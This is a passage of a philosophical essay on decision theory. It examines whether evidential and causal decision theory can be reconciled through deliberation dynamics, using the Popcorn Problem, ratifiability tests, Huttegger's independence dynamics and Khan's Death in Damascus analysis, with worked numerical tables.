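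On Porter's account, as on Huttegger's, urgency lies outside preference, but Porter's makes this look less like a defect, because both causal and evidential reasoners need a standard for when to stop deliberating. But this doesn't help Eells argue from urgency to taking both boxes. The agent's act settles whether she gets the thousand at the same moment as it settles whether she gets what is in the opaque box, and neither is more urgent than the other. Such a standard could give her a reason to stop deliberating, but it would give her no reason to prefer two boxes to one.

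## Does the method work when neither act is better in every state?

The cases so far have all had a dominant act. Once the evidential gap closes, that act has the higher conditional expected utility whether the agent has become confident of the good state or the bad one. Sobel objected that even if continual recalculation always closes the gap, it leads to the causal answer only when there is a dominant act.

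### The Popcorn Problem

In Sobel's counterexample, a woman in a cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so she has decided to stay in her seat. She is also nearly sure that the word "POPCORN!!!" flashes on the screen, too fast to notice consciously, if and only if there is popcorn to buy. She considers herself highly suggestible and believes that she will change her mind and go to the lobby if and only if this signal influences her.

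Sobel ranks the outcomes only as very good, so-so, bad and very bad. The following utilities are an illustration:

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 |

Going is better if there is popcorn and staying is better if there is none, so neither act is dominant. Suppose she thinks it 2 per cent likely that there is popcorn. Learning that she was going would raise this to 95 per cent, and learning that she was staying would lower it to 1 per cent. (For these figures to fit together, she must give herself about a 1 per cent chance of going.) The evidential values are

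V(go) = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9

V(stay) = 0.01 × (−2) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.02,

and the causal values are

U(go) = 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × (−10) = −9.6

U(stay) = 0.02 × (−2) + 0.98 × 0 = −0.04.

She should go to the lobby according to evidential theory and stay in her seat according to causal theory. Sobel thinks staying is plainly the only sensible choice for someone who is nearly sure there is no popcorn.

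### What recalculation does to her

In Newcomb's problem, the difference between the two evidential values depends only on the gap. Here it is

V(go) − V(stay) = 20 × P(popcorn | go) + 2 × P(popcorn | stay) − 10.

When the gap closes, both conditional probabilities equal p, her overall probability of popcorn at that point, and the difference becomes 22p − 10. Going is then better if p is above 5/11, or about 0.45, and staying is better if p is below 5/11.

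Her first calculation puts going ahead by 9.02, so she starts to lean towards it. She regards going as a sign of popcorn, so the leaning raises her probability of popcorn. The next table shows one way in which her deliberation might continue, with the gap closing as Eells wanted:

| Stage | P(go) | P(popcorn given go) | P(popcorn given stay) | P(popcorn) | V(go) | V(stay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
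| Start | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 9 | −0.02 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 9 | −0.90 |
| End | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 9 | −1.88 |

Going to the lobby has the higher conditional expected utility throughout, and each calculation makes her more certain that she will go. By the end, her act gives her almost no further evidence about the popcorn, as Eells predicted, and she decides to go.

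Urgency can't help here, because she never reaches a tie that she would need to leave. If she stops early, she goes to the lobby. If she jumps to near-certainty after her first calculation and checks again, she still finds that going is better. Such long steps could lead a hasty agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but here they only make her decide to go sooner.

Sobel concludes that no version of Eells' defence can work in this case. He suspects that Eells would have given up on "tickles" much sooner if he had not concentrated on problems with a dominant act. Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between dominance and maximising utility. Philosophers later saw it as a conflict between two conceptions of utility, a view that Sobel traces to a 1972 letter from Stalnaker to Lewis. On that view, it is incidental that two-boxing is dominant.

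### Is her growing confidence justified?

Eells denied in 1989 that the Popcorn Problem was a counterexample. One possible defence is that the agent has real evidence for raising her probability of popcorn. She believes that only the signal would make her go, and she has now noticed that she is inclined to go. If this makes popcorn 95 per cent likely, going also maximises utility in causal theory, since U(go) is then 9 and U(stay) is −1.9. Going is therefore rational on both theories at the end of her deliberation, and staying was rational only on the beliefs she had before deliberating.

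Sobel can answer that she has learned no such thing. To raise her probability of popcorn from 2 to 95 per cent, the inclination would have to be about 930 times as likely with the signal as without it. But she leans towards going because she calculated that V(go) is 9, and she would have got the same figure in a theatre with no popcorn. Seidenfeld's objection that the output of a calculation is not new evidence is especially strong here.

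A defender of Eells could try to use this answer. If the woman realises that she would go to the lobby because of her arithmetic alone, she should no longer treat going as evidence of the signal. Her probability of popcorn given that she goes then falls towards 2 per cent, V(go) falls towards −9.6, and she stays. The gap doesn't have to close completely. If her other probabilities haven't changed, staying has the higher value once the gap is below about 0.48.

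But she can't easily stop there. Once she calculates that staying is better, her calculation no longer explains why she would go. If she went anyway, the most likely explanation would again be the signal, so the gap opens and going looks better. She could avoid going back and forth if she were sure that the signal could move her only through desires she would notice, as the metatickle argument requires, but nothing in the story gives her reason to think so.

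Sobel says that her conditional probabilities could have a different basis, such as a manager who reliably predicts what customers will do and stocks popcorn accordingly. The defence is much stronger in that version, because a good predictor would also foresee her arithmetic, and so she learns something about what he has stocked when she discovers that it favours going. The Popcorn Problem seems to refute Eells' general claim only if the cause of the correlation, like the signal, does not depend on how she calculates.

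### Staying is not ratifiable

Jeffrey's test of ratifiability might seem to offer evidential theory a way out, because it doesn't require the agent to watch herself deliberate. Sobel states it precisely. Let a* be the decision to do act a, and let V(b | a*) be the conditional expected utility that act b would have if the agent were certain of that decision. Then a is ratifiable if and only if

V(a | a*) ≥ V(b | a*) for every alternative b.

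Suppose the woman has decided to go. She would then be nearly sure of popcorn. If something stopped her, it would be an accident such as a stroke, which has no connection with the popcorn, so staying would not be evidence against it. Now suppose she has made a final decision to stay. If she found herself going after all, the natural explanation would be that the signal had undone her decision, so going would still be strong evidence of popcorn. With the same figures as before, the conditional expected utilities are:

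| Her decision | V(go), given the decision | V(stay), given the decision |
|---|---|---|
| to go | 9 | −1.9 |
| to stay | 9 | −0.02 |

Going is ratifiable and staying is not, so a rule that tells her to make ratifiable decisions sends her to the lobby as well.

The argument requires that she could go knowingly and intentionally without having decided to, since her decision to stay is final. Sobel accepts this because he thinks only deliberate acts need a prior decision. He considers the case more damaging to Jeffrey's rule than van Fraassen's prisoners, who have to suppose that the same odd accident would strike them both. The comparison is fair, because a suggestible person who believes in subliminal advertising has an obvious reason to connect her slips with the popcorn.

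### Does causal decision theory need metatickles too?

Armendt reports that Eells turned this criticism against causal theory in 1985, by describing a problem in which causal theory recommends an act that isn't ratifiable although a ratifiable one is available. Eells thought the ratifiable act was right, and concluded that causal theorists must also take metatickles into account to avoid counterexamples. If that is correct, evidential theorists are no worse off than causal theorists for needing a theory of deliberation.

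Eells and Harper presented a simpler version in 1987. An agent has three options, A, B and C. A very accurate predictor has forecast only whether or not she will choose C, and her choice has no influence on the forecast. The payoffs are:

| | Forecast: she chooses C | Forecast: she does not choose C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Let f be her probability that the predictor forecast C. The causal expected utilities are

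U(A) = 5f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 4f

U(B) = 2f + 3(1 − f) = 3 − f

U(C) = 4f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + 2f.

B is best if f is below 1/3, C is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and A is best above 1/2. Causal advice therefore depends on what she happens to believe about the forecast when she starts.

If she had chosen A, she would be nearly sure that the predictor had not forecast C, and B would look better, by 3 to 1. If she had chosen C, she would be nearly sure that he had forecast it, and A would look better, by 5 to 4. If she had chosen B, it would still look best. Only B is ratifiable, and Eells and Harper both thought she should choose it.

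Simple evidential theory doesn't recommend B either. It recommends C, because with a nearly perfect predictor V(A) is about 1, V(B) about 3 and V(C) about 4. Eells needs metatickles in this example to correct his own theory as well as the causal one.

### Harper's screening rule

Harper agreed with Eells about the answer but thought causal theory could reach it without metatickles, with his rule of maximising causal expected utility among only the ratifiable options. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986), he defends the rule by arguing that committing to an unratifiable act gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational. Wolfgang Schwarz describes this kind of constraint as a popular early-1980s response to apparent counterexamples to causal theory.

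Harper's test for ratifiability differs from Jeffrey's. In Harper's, the agent supposes that she chooses an act, adjusts her probabilities for the states accordingly, then compares all her options by the causal formula, holding those probabilities fixed. In the three-option case only B passes, whatever f is.

His test also gives a different result in the Popcorn Problem. If we suppose that the woman goes, popcorn is 95 per cent likely, and going has a utility of 9, compared with −1.9 for staying. If we suppose that she stays, popcorn is 1 per cent likely, and staying has a utility of −0.02, compared with −9.8 for going. Both acts are therefore ratifiable. At her starting probability of 2 per cent, staying has the higher causal utility, so Harper's rule gives the answer Sobel wanted. Jeffrey's version failed because it still counted the good news she would get from acting against her own decision.

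The rule has trouble with a game invented by Skyrms, in which a very good predictor has hidden money under three shells. If he predicted that the agent would pick shell 1, he put ten cents under it and nothing under the others. If he predicted shell 2, he put $10 under it and $100 under shell 3. If he predicted shell 3, he put $20 under it and $200 under shell 2. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, so the rule tells her to take the ten cents, although people who pick shell 3 nearly always get $20.

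Harper replies that she can also let chance decide. Suppose she picks shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and her probabilities for the predictor's forecast match these odds. Both shells are then worth about $73, so neither is better than the mixture, and the mixture is ratifiable. Harper regards cases where nothing is ratifiable as pathological, and doesn't mind if causal theory makes no recommendation in them.

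Paul Weirich was not satisfied. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, he assumes that the agent can't randomise and holds that she should then take shell 3. He also objects to choosing among the ratifiable options by their expected utilities at the last moment for deliberation. (Sobel had proposed a forerunner of Harper's rule in 1983.)

Skyrms' nice demon illustrates the objection. He gives the agent a reward of 1 for doing act 1 if he predicted it, and 2 for doing act 2 if he predicted that. Both acts are ratifiable. Under the rule, if her probability at the last moment that he predicted act 1 is above 2/3, she should do act 1 and collect the smaller reward. Weirich argues that these expected utilities are out of date by the time she decides, because they leave out the evidence her decision provides. He allows that the advice may be plausible for people whose thinking takes time. Eells' agent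 does take time to think, so the objection has less force in the setting that matters for urgency.

*Decisions in Dynamic Settings* proposes a different rule. An agent should reject an option if, supposing she chooses it, another looks better and no series of further improvements would lead her back to the first. Among the remaining options, she should choose the one with the best expected outcome on the supposition that she chooses it. In the three-option case, this eliminates A but not C. If she chooses C, A looks better, but choosing A would make C look better again. The rule recommends C over B because C is worth 4 to those who choose it and B is worth 3. So not every critic of simple causal theory shares the intuition on which Eells based his charge.

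Ratifiability still has defenders. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (2023) uses a causal version of it to argue that, under plausible assumptions, free evidence can always be worth having, even when choosing to learn is a symptom of something.

### Was the causal advice wrong?

Armendt rejects the premise that Eells and Harper share. He finds it obvious that an agent should choose A if her probability for the forecast makes A best, and C if it makes C best. Suppose she thinks it 90 per cent likely that the predictor forecast C. Then A is worth 4.6 to her and B 2.1. If she takes B because it is ratifiable, she gives up 2.5 in expected utility for a choice she would still be happy with afterwards. Armendt thinks it pleasant when the ratifiable act also has the highest causal expected utility, but when it doesn't, he would give up ratifiability.

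One could object that people who choose A nearly always get 1, while those who choose B nearly always get 3. Armendt dismisses this as the kind of reasoning one-boxers use in Newcomb's problem. Eells and Harper can hardly rely on it either, because people who choose C do even better, so their case for B has to rest on B's stability.

A better objection is that an agent who watches herself deliberate may become dissatisfied with the first recommendation. Armendt agrees that she should use whatever she learns before she chooses, but he sees no conflict with causal theory, because she can apply it again to her new beliefs. He doesn't think the theory is flawed if agents who learn from their deliberation choose differently from agents who don't. He also doubts that every plausible way of learning would lead to B.

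Two invented deliberators support that doubt. Both initially think they are 40 per cent likely to choose C and 30 per cent likely to choose each of A and B, and both let f equal their current probability of choosing C. One follows the Darwin dynamic. C looks best at first, so f rises, and A soon overtakes B. She ends up equally likely to choose A or C, each worth 3 to her, and almost certain not to choose B, which is worth 2.5.

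The other deliberator, who is in a hurry, becomes 90 per cent sure after each calculation that she will choose the option that currently looks best, and divides the remainder equally between the others. She jumps first to C, then to A and then to B, where she stays. Eells wanted urgency to produce this behaviour, and it requires far less certainty here than with the usual payoffs in Newcomb's problem. But she has still used the causal formula at every step.

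Armendt admits that the disagreement comes down partly to intuitions about the right choice. Even if Eells is right about B, his charge doesn't answer the Popcorn Problem. A causal reasoner in that cinema can monitor her deliberation as closely as Eells likes. Staying leads by 9.56 in her first calculation, and as she becomes surer that she will stay, her probability of popcorn falls from 2 per cent towards 1 per cent and the lead grows to 9.78. She and the evidential reasoner start with the same beliefs and desires, and both learn from their own inclinations, but only the evidential reasoner goes to the lobby.

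## Can the two theories be brought together without urgency?

Skyrms derived indecision from two assumptions, that the law of motion holds and that the gap closes only as the agent becomes sure of her act. Eells gave up the first assumption, while Huttegger keeps it and gives up the second. Huttegger's agent feels no urgency to decide and never has to jump past a tie. She keeps learning about herself even when neither act looks better, and in his model this leads her to take both boxes.

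### A gap that closes with time

Huttegger treats P(M | A1) and P(M | A2) as quantities that change in their own right, alongside x, the agent's probability of taking both boxes. He assumes that the agent expects the two to be equal when she finishes deliberating, whatever she has or hasn't decided by then. Until that point they approach each other:

- P(M | A2) rises while it is below P(M | A1), and falls while it is above;
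- P(M | A1) falls while it is above P(M | A2), and rises while it is below;
- once the two are equal, the difference between them stays at zero.

Huttegger calls these conditions the independence dynamics. He calls the set of states in which the two probabilities are equal the Eells-Jeffrey manifold (a manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent). On it the gap, d, is zero, and by the third condition an agent who reaches it never leaves. Her act then gives her no evidence about the box, so two-boxing is ahead by 1,000 and x rises towards 1 under the law of motion.

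None of the three conditions contains x. An agent's act can become less informative even while she stays exactly as undecided as she was, because she has learned in the meantime what she believes and wants.

### Heading for one box and turning round

Huttegger starts with a simple version in which P(M | A1) = 1 − P(M | A2), so the predictor is equally reliable about both choices. Write y for P(M | A2). The gap is then 1 − 2y, and

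V(A1) − V(A2) = 1,000,000(1 − 2y) − 1,000 = 999,000 − 2,000,000y.

The acts tie at y = 0.4995, and two-boxing is ahead for any higher value. The independence dynamics move y towards 0.5 from any starting value, so y eventually exceeds 0.4995. An agent facing the nine-in-ten predictor starts with y at 0.1. At first she moves towards one-boxing, and x falls. As she learns more about herself, the lead of one-boxing shrinks, and once y has passed 0.4995 she begins to move towards two-boxing.

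The model gives directions and no speeds. To see a whole path, suppose that the gap halves in every round and that x follows the Darwin dynamic:

| Round | Gap, d | y | Lead of one-boxing | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 799,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 399,000 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 199,000 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 49,000 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.0125 | 0.494 | 11,500 | 0.022 |
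| 9 | 0.0016 | 0.4992 | 560 | 0.0215 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.4996 | −220 | 0.0215 |

From round 10, x rises very slowly, because the Darwin dynamic depends on the ratio of the acts' values, which are now about 500,000 and 501,000. She needs some 1,900 more rounds to be evenly divided between the acts again, and about 4,200 to be 99 per cent sure of taking both boxes. If she acted on her current ranking, she could take both boxes at round 10.

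In this version, deliberation ends with x at 1 and y at 0.5 from almost any starting point. Agents who start with an extreme probability may be exceptions, since Huttegger notes that they keep it under many rules. An agent certain that the predictor never errs has y at 0, and the law of motion leads her to take one box. Seidenfeld's objection about infallible predictors therefore still stands.

Why should the agent end up thinking it an even chance that the million is there? Huttegger calls this an artefact of the simplification, and a short calculation shows what it involves. Her probability that the predictor has made a mistake is

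x × P(M | A2) + (1 − x) × P(not M | A1) = xy + (1 − x)y = y.

As y rises from 0.1 to 0.5, she goes from trusting the predictor to thinking him no better than a coin toss. It is hard to see how she could learn that by examining her own beliefs and desires.

He therefore lets the two conditional probabilities vary independently. The possible states now fill a cube whose dimensions are x and the two conditional probabilities, and the zero-gap states form a flat diagonal slice through it. As before, the gap closes, and x rises once the gap is below 0.001. The two sets of conditions leave open what the agent ends up believing about the box. Huttegger offers one way to settle this, in which an agent who is certain of taking both boxes becomes certain that the opaque one is empty. Both conditional probabilities then end at 0, and she trusts the predictor completely. This ending is much more natural,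 because her act is uninformative only in that she already knows what the predictor foresaw. Khan remarks that the different endings affect how fortunate the agent thinks she is, but not what she does.

### How fragile is Skyrms' resting point?

When Skyrms' deliberator reaches a tie, x stops changing, and so does her gap, which depends on x alone. Huttegger asks why a sophisticated agent should stop thinking there. Her act is still evidence about the box, so she may have more to find out. In his model, x stops changing only for an instant at the tie. The gap continues to shrink, and when it has fallen from 0.001 to 0.0009, the expected utility of two-boxing is higher by 100.

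He also considers an agent who pauses her self-examination whenever the acts tie. She has a resting point like Skyrms', but the slightest reduction in the gap puts two-boxing ahead, and she resumes her self-examination. If the gap instead widens to 0.0011, one-boxing leads by 100, and she resumes her self-examination, which closes the gap to 0.001 again, restoring the tie. She can therefore remain at the tie only until something reduces the gap.

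Skyrms' reasoning holds if the gap depends on x alone. In that case nothing could disturb the gap without also disturbing x, or the reverse, and the resting point would be as stable as he said. The disagreement is over whether the gap closes when agents are sure of their act or when they know the attitudes behind it. The metatickle argument was about knowing one's attitudes, so Huttegger's assumption seems closer to Eells' original idea than the one Eells kept in 1984.

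However, Huttegger assumes that the agent expects the gap to close, which is a large part of what Eells and Jeffrey were trying to prove. His model therefore shows only that if self-knowledge closes the gap, Skyrms' law of motion won't prevent her from taking both boxes.

The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the law. Huttegger defends the law for agents who take an act's current expected utility as the best estimate of its final one. But an agent who expects the gap to end at zero can already work out that two-boxing will finish 1,000 ahead. For her, one-boxing's present lead of 799,000 is a poor estimate of the final difference, and she ought to lean towards two boxes from the start. That would spare her the detour, but her confidence about how deliberation will end would then settle what the deliberation was supposed to settle.

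### Integrity and Ramsey's thesis

Huttegger doesn't claim that the gap always closes. Deliberation may repeat itself without producing information, and the agent may be unable to get some of the evidence. The important case is an agent who believes the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can find out herself. Paul Weirich's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in October 2024, reports the same limit.

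Huttegger introduces a notion of integrity to describe such cases. An agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her probabilities, her utilities and a decision rule that she regards as the correct standard. If she has learned everything she can about her own attitudes and her act is still evidence about the box, she must think that something else also influences her choice, so she doesn't regard herself as acting with integrity.

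The condition also covers an objection that the philosopher Paul Horwich made to Eells. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, an agent may know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it. She may doubt that she maximises expected utility, and then her choice can still give her evidence about the prediction. Eells designed his 1984 model partly to meet this objection. On Huttegger's account, her doubt is about her own integrity, and he does not claim that evidential theory will lead her to take both boxes.

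Huttegger compares his view with Frank Ramsey's thesis that a present volition of ours is, for us, "irrelevant to any past event". Other people may treat my act as a sign of what happened earlier, and so may I later, but not while I am deciding. If Ramsey was right, no deliberator can treat her choice as evidence about a box that the predictor filled yesterday. The gap is then zero from the beginning, and evidential theory favours two boxes without any dynamics. Huttegger makes the weaker claim that the past is evidentially independent of the act only for agents who act with integrity. An agent without integrity is partly in the position of an observer, for whom her own act is one more piece of evidence.

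With the usual payoffs, the two theories agree only if hidden influences have almost no effect on the agent's choice, because one-boxing and two-boxing tie when the predictor is right 50.05 per cent of the time. If those influences let him be right 51 per cent of the time, given everything she knows about herself, one-boxing's expected payoff is higher by 19,000. For the smoker whose options tie at a gap of 0.1, the corresponding limit is looser, at 55 per cent.

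An agent facing Newcomb's problem may have reason to doubt her integrity. The story leaves the predictor's method open, and many people imagine a predictor who understands the agent better than she understands herself. Huttegger finds nothing obviously irrational in believing that such a predictor exists. This brings back Lewis's complaint in a stronger form. Lewis was worried about people who are only partly rational, but here an agent with an accurate view of her own limits is still advised to take one box.

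Huttegger replies that the causal reasoner is no better off in this respect. If hidden factors influence her too, she takes both boxes without believing that only her probabilities and desires determine her decision, and so she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons". Sobel had made the opposite charge in 1994. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that even when evidential theory gives the right recommendation, it doesn't do so for the right reasons. Sobel's charge seems stronger, because the causal reasoner's reason for taking both boxes, the extra $1,000, is just as good if hidden factors influence her.

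### Does the objection to Eells rebound?

Huttegger objected to urgency because an agent's attitude to speed is not among her preferences. Yet he grants that when the gap closes only partly, "questions of timing" become crucial in his own model. For the agent to end up taking both boxes, the gap must become small enough to reverse her inclination towards one box, though it needn't reach zero. Huttegger says that this depends on how strong the independence dynamics are compared with the law of motion, that is, on whether she gets to know herself faster than she makes up her mind.

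Two invented agents show how this can change the decision. Both start at x = 0.5 with the nine-in-ten predictor, follow the Darwin dynamic, and stop examining themselves and act once they are 99 per cent sure of what they will do. The first halves her gap in each round, like the agent in the table. She is never more than 98 per cent sure of one box, so she keeps going. At round 10 she starts to become less sure of one box, and she eventually takes both. The second reduces her gap by only a tenth in each round. After three rounds her gap is still 0.58, but she is 99.6 per cent sure of one box, so she takes it.

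The two women began with the same probabilities and utilities and applied the same theory. They chose differently because one discovered her own attitudes more quickly. This is much like the dependence on temperament that Huttegger criticised in Eells' account. If a reconciliation may use only the agent's probabilities and preferences, Huttegger's doesn't qualify in such cases either.

Huttegger does have an answer. In his model, the speed at which the gap closes is the speed at which the agent learns, and she learns nothing from wishing to be finished. Moreover, Eells' agent would settle at the tie if she had unlimited time and no urgency, whereas Huttegger's agent ends up taking both boxes however fast she learns, provided that the gap closes completely and she has unlimited time. The objection therefore applies to his own model only when one of those two conditions fails.

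Urgency has opposite effects in the two models. Eells needed it to move his agent away from the tie between one-boxing and two-boxing. In Huttegger's model, it would make the agent act before reaching the tie, while one-boxing still had the higher expected utility.

### Death in Damascus

Khan examined the model in July 2023, when Huttegger's paper was still forthcoming, and her response seems to be the only detailed one so far. She accepts his result for Newcomb's problem and applies the same dynamics to a problem in which neither act is dominant.

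Gibbard and Harper brought the story into decision theory in 1978, though Armendt notes that versions of it date back to at least the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death duly finds him, because Aleppo was the city written in his appointment book. Death draws up the book weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies only if it names the city he is in. In Khan's version the traveller is called Tereza. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing costs her 1:

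| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death is right 99 times in 100. The simple evidential calculation gives V(stay) = 0.1 and V(flee) = −0.9. Tereza expects to die either way, so she stays to avoid the journey.

The causal reasoner has more trouble. Let q be her probability that Death will be in Aleppo. Then U(stay) is 10q and U(flee) is 9 − 10q, so fleeing is better if q is below 0.45 and staying is better if it is above. But leaning towards fleeing raises q, which makes staying look better, and leaning towards staying does the reverse. Under a continuous rule that seeks the good, she comes to rest at the tie. Joyce's version of causal theory allows her to use a chance device if she has one, and Khan says it prescribes fleeing with probability 0.474. With the payoffs in the table the figure should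 be about 0.449, since q = 0.01 + 0.98 × P(flee) and q must be 0.45 at the tie. (A probability of 0.474 would fit a journey that lowered the payoff by half a unit.) Khan's argument depends on whether Huttegger's evidential deliberator would arrive at this mixture, which is the only ratifiable choice, and not on the exact number.

### A sum instead of a difference

Write s for P(Aleppo | stay) and f for P(Aleppo | flee). Then V(stay) = 10s and V(flee) = 9 − 10f, and

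V(stay) − V(flee) = 10(s + f) − 9.

The acts tie whenever the two conditional probabilities add up to 0.9. These states form what Khan calls the plane of indifference in Huttegger's cube. The law of motion makes Tereza more confident that she will stay when her state is above the plane, and more confident that she will flee when it is below.

The independence dynamics bring s and f together without fixing where they meet. Khan thinks they most plausibly meet halfway, because both reflect Death's reliability and Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. Khan calls this the shortest-path version. If s rises by as much as f falls, their sum stays the same, and so does the difference between the values of the two acts. Tereza therefore can't cross the plane, and the side she starts on determines what she does.

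With s at 0.01 and f at 0.99, the sum is 1. Both probabilities move to 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and she ends up certain that she will stay. If f had been 0.85, the sum would have been 0.86 and she would have ended up certain that she would flee. In both cases the same option leads by the same amount at the end as in her first calculation, so her self-examination has not changed the ranking. She remains undecided only if the sum is exactly 0.9, and then she keeps her initial inclination.

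Newcomb's problem has a plane of indifference too, but there the equation is

V(A1) − V(A2) = 1,000,000 × [P(M | A1) − P(M | A2)] − 1,000,

and the acts tie when the difference between the probabilities is 0.001. The independence dynamics reduce exactly this difference. Geometrically, the plane runs parallel to the zero-gap set, a short distance away on the side where one-boxing is good news. An agent who starts with a gap of 0.8 has to pass through the plane to reach a gap of zero, whatever route she takes. In Death in Damascus the plane cuts through the zero-gap set at a right angle, and the shortest path runs alongside it.

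The contrast comes from the payoffs, since the same act is better by the same amount in both states of Newcomb's problem, whereas the better act in Death in Damascus depends on the state. Tereza therefore still needs to know how likely Death is to be in Aleppo, even when the gap is zero. Khan proves the result for a class of such tables. If survival has utility a, death has utility b and the journey reduces utility by c, the acts tie when the two probabilities add up to (a − b − c)/(a − b). Doubling c from 1 to 2 lowers the sum from 0.9 to 0.8, so Tereza must be more confident that Death is in Damascus before she flees.

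According to Khan, Tereza can reach the causal mixture only if the conditional probabilities do not take the shortest path. The speeds of the two processes must also bring her to the zero-gap set at exactly the point where the acts tie and her probability of fleeing is the causal one. Khan finds such a reconciliation forced, and concludes that the metatickle approach has so far failed to reconcile the two theories in problems of decision instability.

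### Should her beliefs stop moving when the gap closes?

Khan's conclusion is right for the dynamics she studies, but it depends on what happens after the gap has closed. Her Tereza ends up certain that she will stay in Damascus while thinking there is an even chance that Death will be in Aleppo. This is odd for someone who believes that Death predicts her correctly 99 times in 100. Her estimate of where Death is has stopped responding to her own inclination, whereas a causal deliberator's estimate keeps responding throughout deliberation.

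The metatickle idea doesn't require this. When the gap is closed, Tereza's act gives her no evidence beyond what she knows of her attitudes, but those attitudes can still give her a good deal of evidence about Death's appointment. Huttegger relies on the same idea when he lets an agent who is certain she will two-box become certain that the box is empty, with both conditional probabilities falling together.

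Suppose that once the gap is zero, Tereza's probability for Aleppo keeps moving towards 0.01 + 0.98 × P(flee), the value based on Death's reliability. If she is nearly sure that she will stay, her probability for Aleppo drops below 0.45, fleeing looks better, and she becomes less sure. If she is nearly sure that she will flee, the reverse happens. With a rule that works continuously, she can come to rest only where P(flee) is about 0.449, and she gets there from any starting point short of certainty, without any delicate adjustment of speeds. The causal deliberator comes to rest at the same point, because the evidential and causal formulas agree whenever the gap is zero and the two deliberators now also revise their beliefs in the same way.

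The repair works because Death in Damascus has a single stable resting point, whereas the Popcorn Problem has two. Once the gap has closed in the Popcorn Problem, the woman's leaning strengthens itself in either direction if her estimate of popcorn follows it. With the earlier illustrative figures, the dividing line between the two directions is a probability of going of about 47 per cent. The causal and the evidential reasoner both start at 1 per cent, but the evidential one leans towards going while the gap is open. She will agree with the causal reasoner only if she gets to know herself before her probability of going passes the dividing line.
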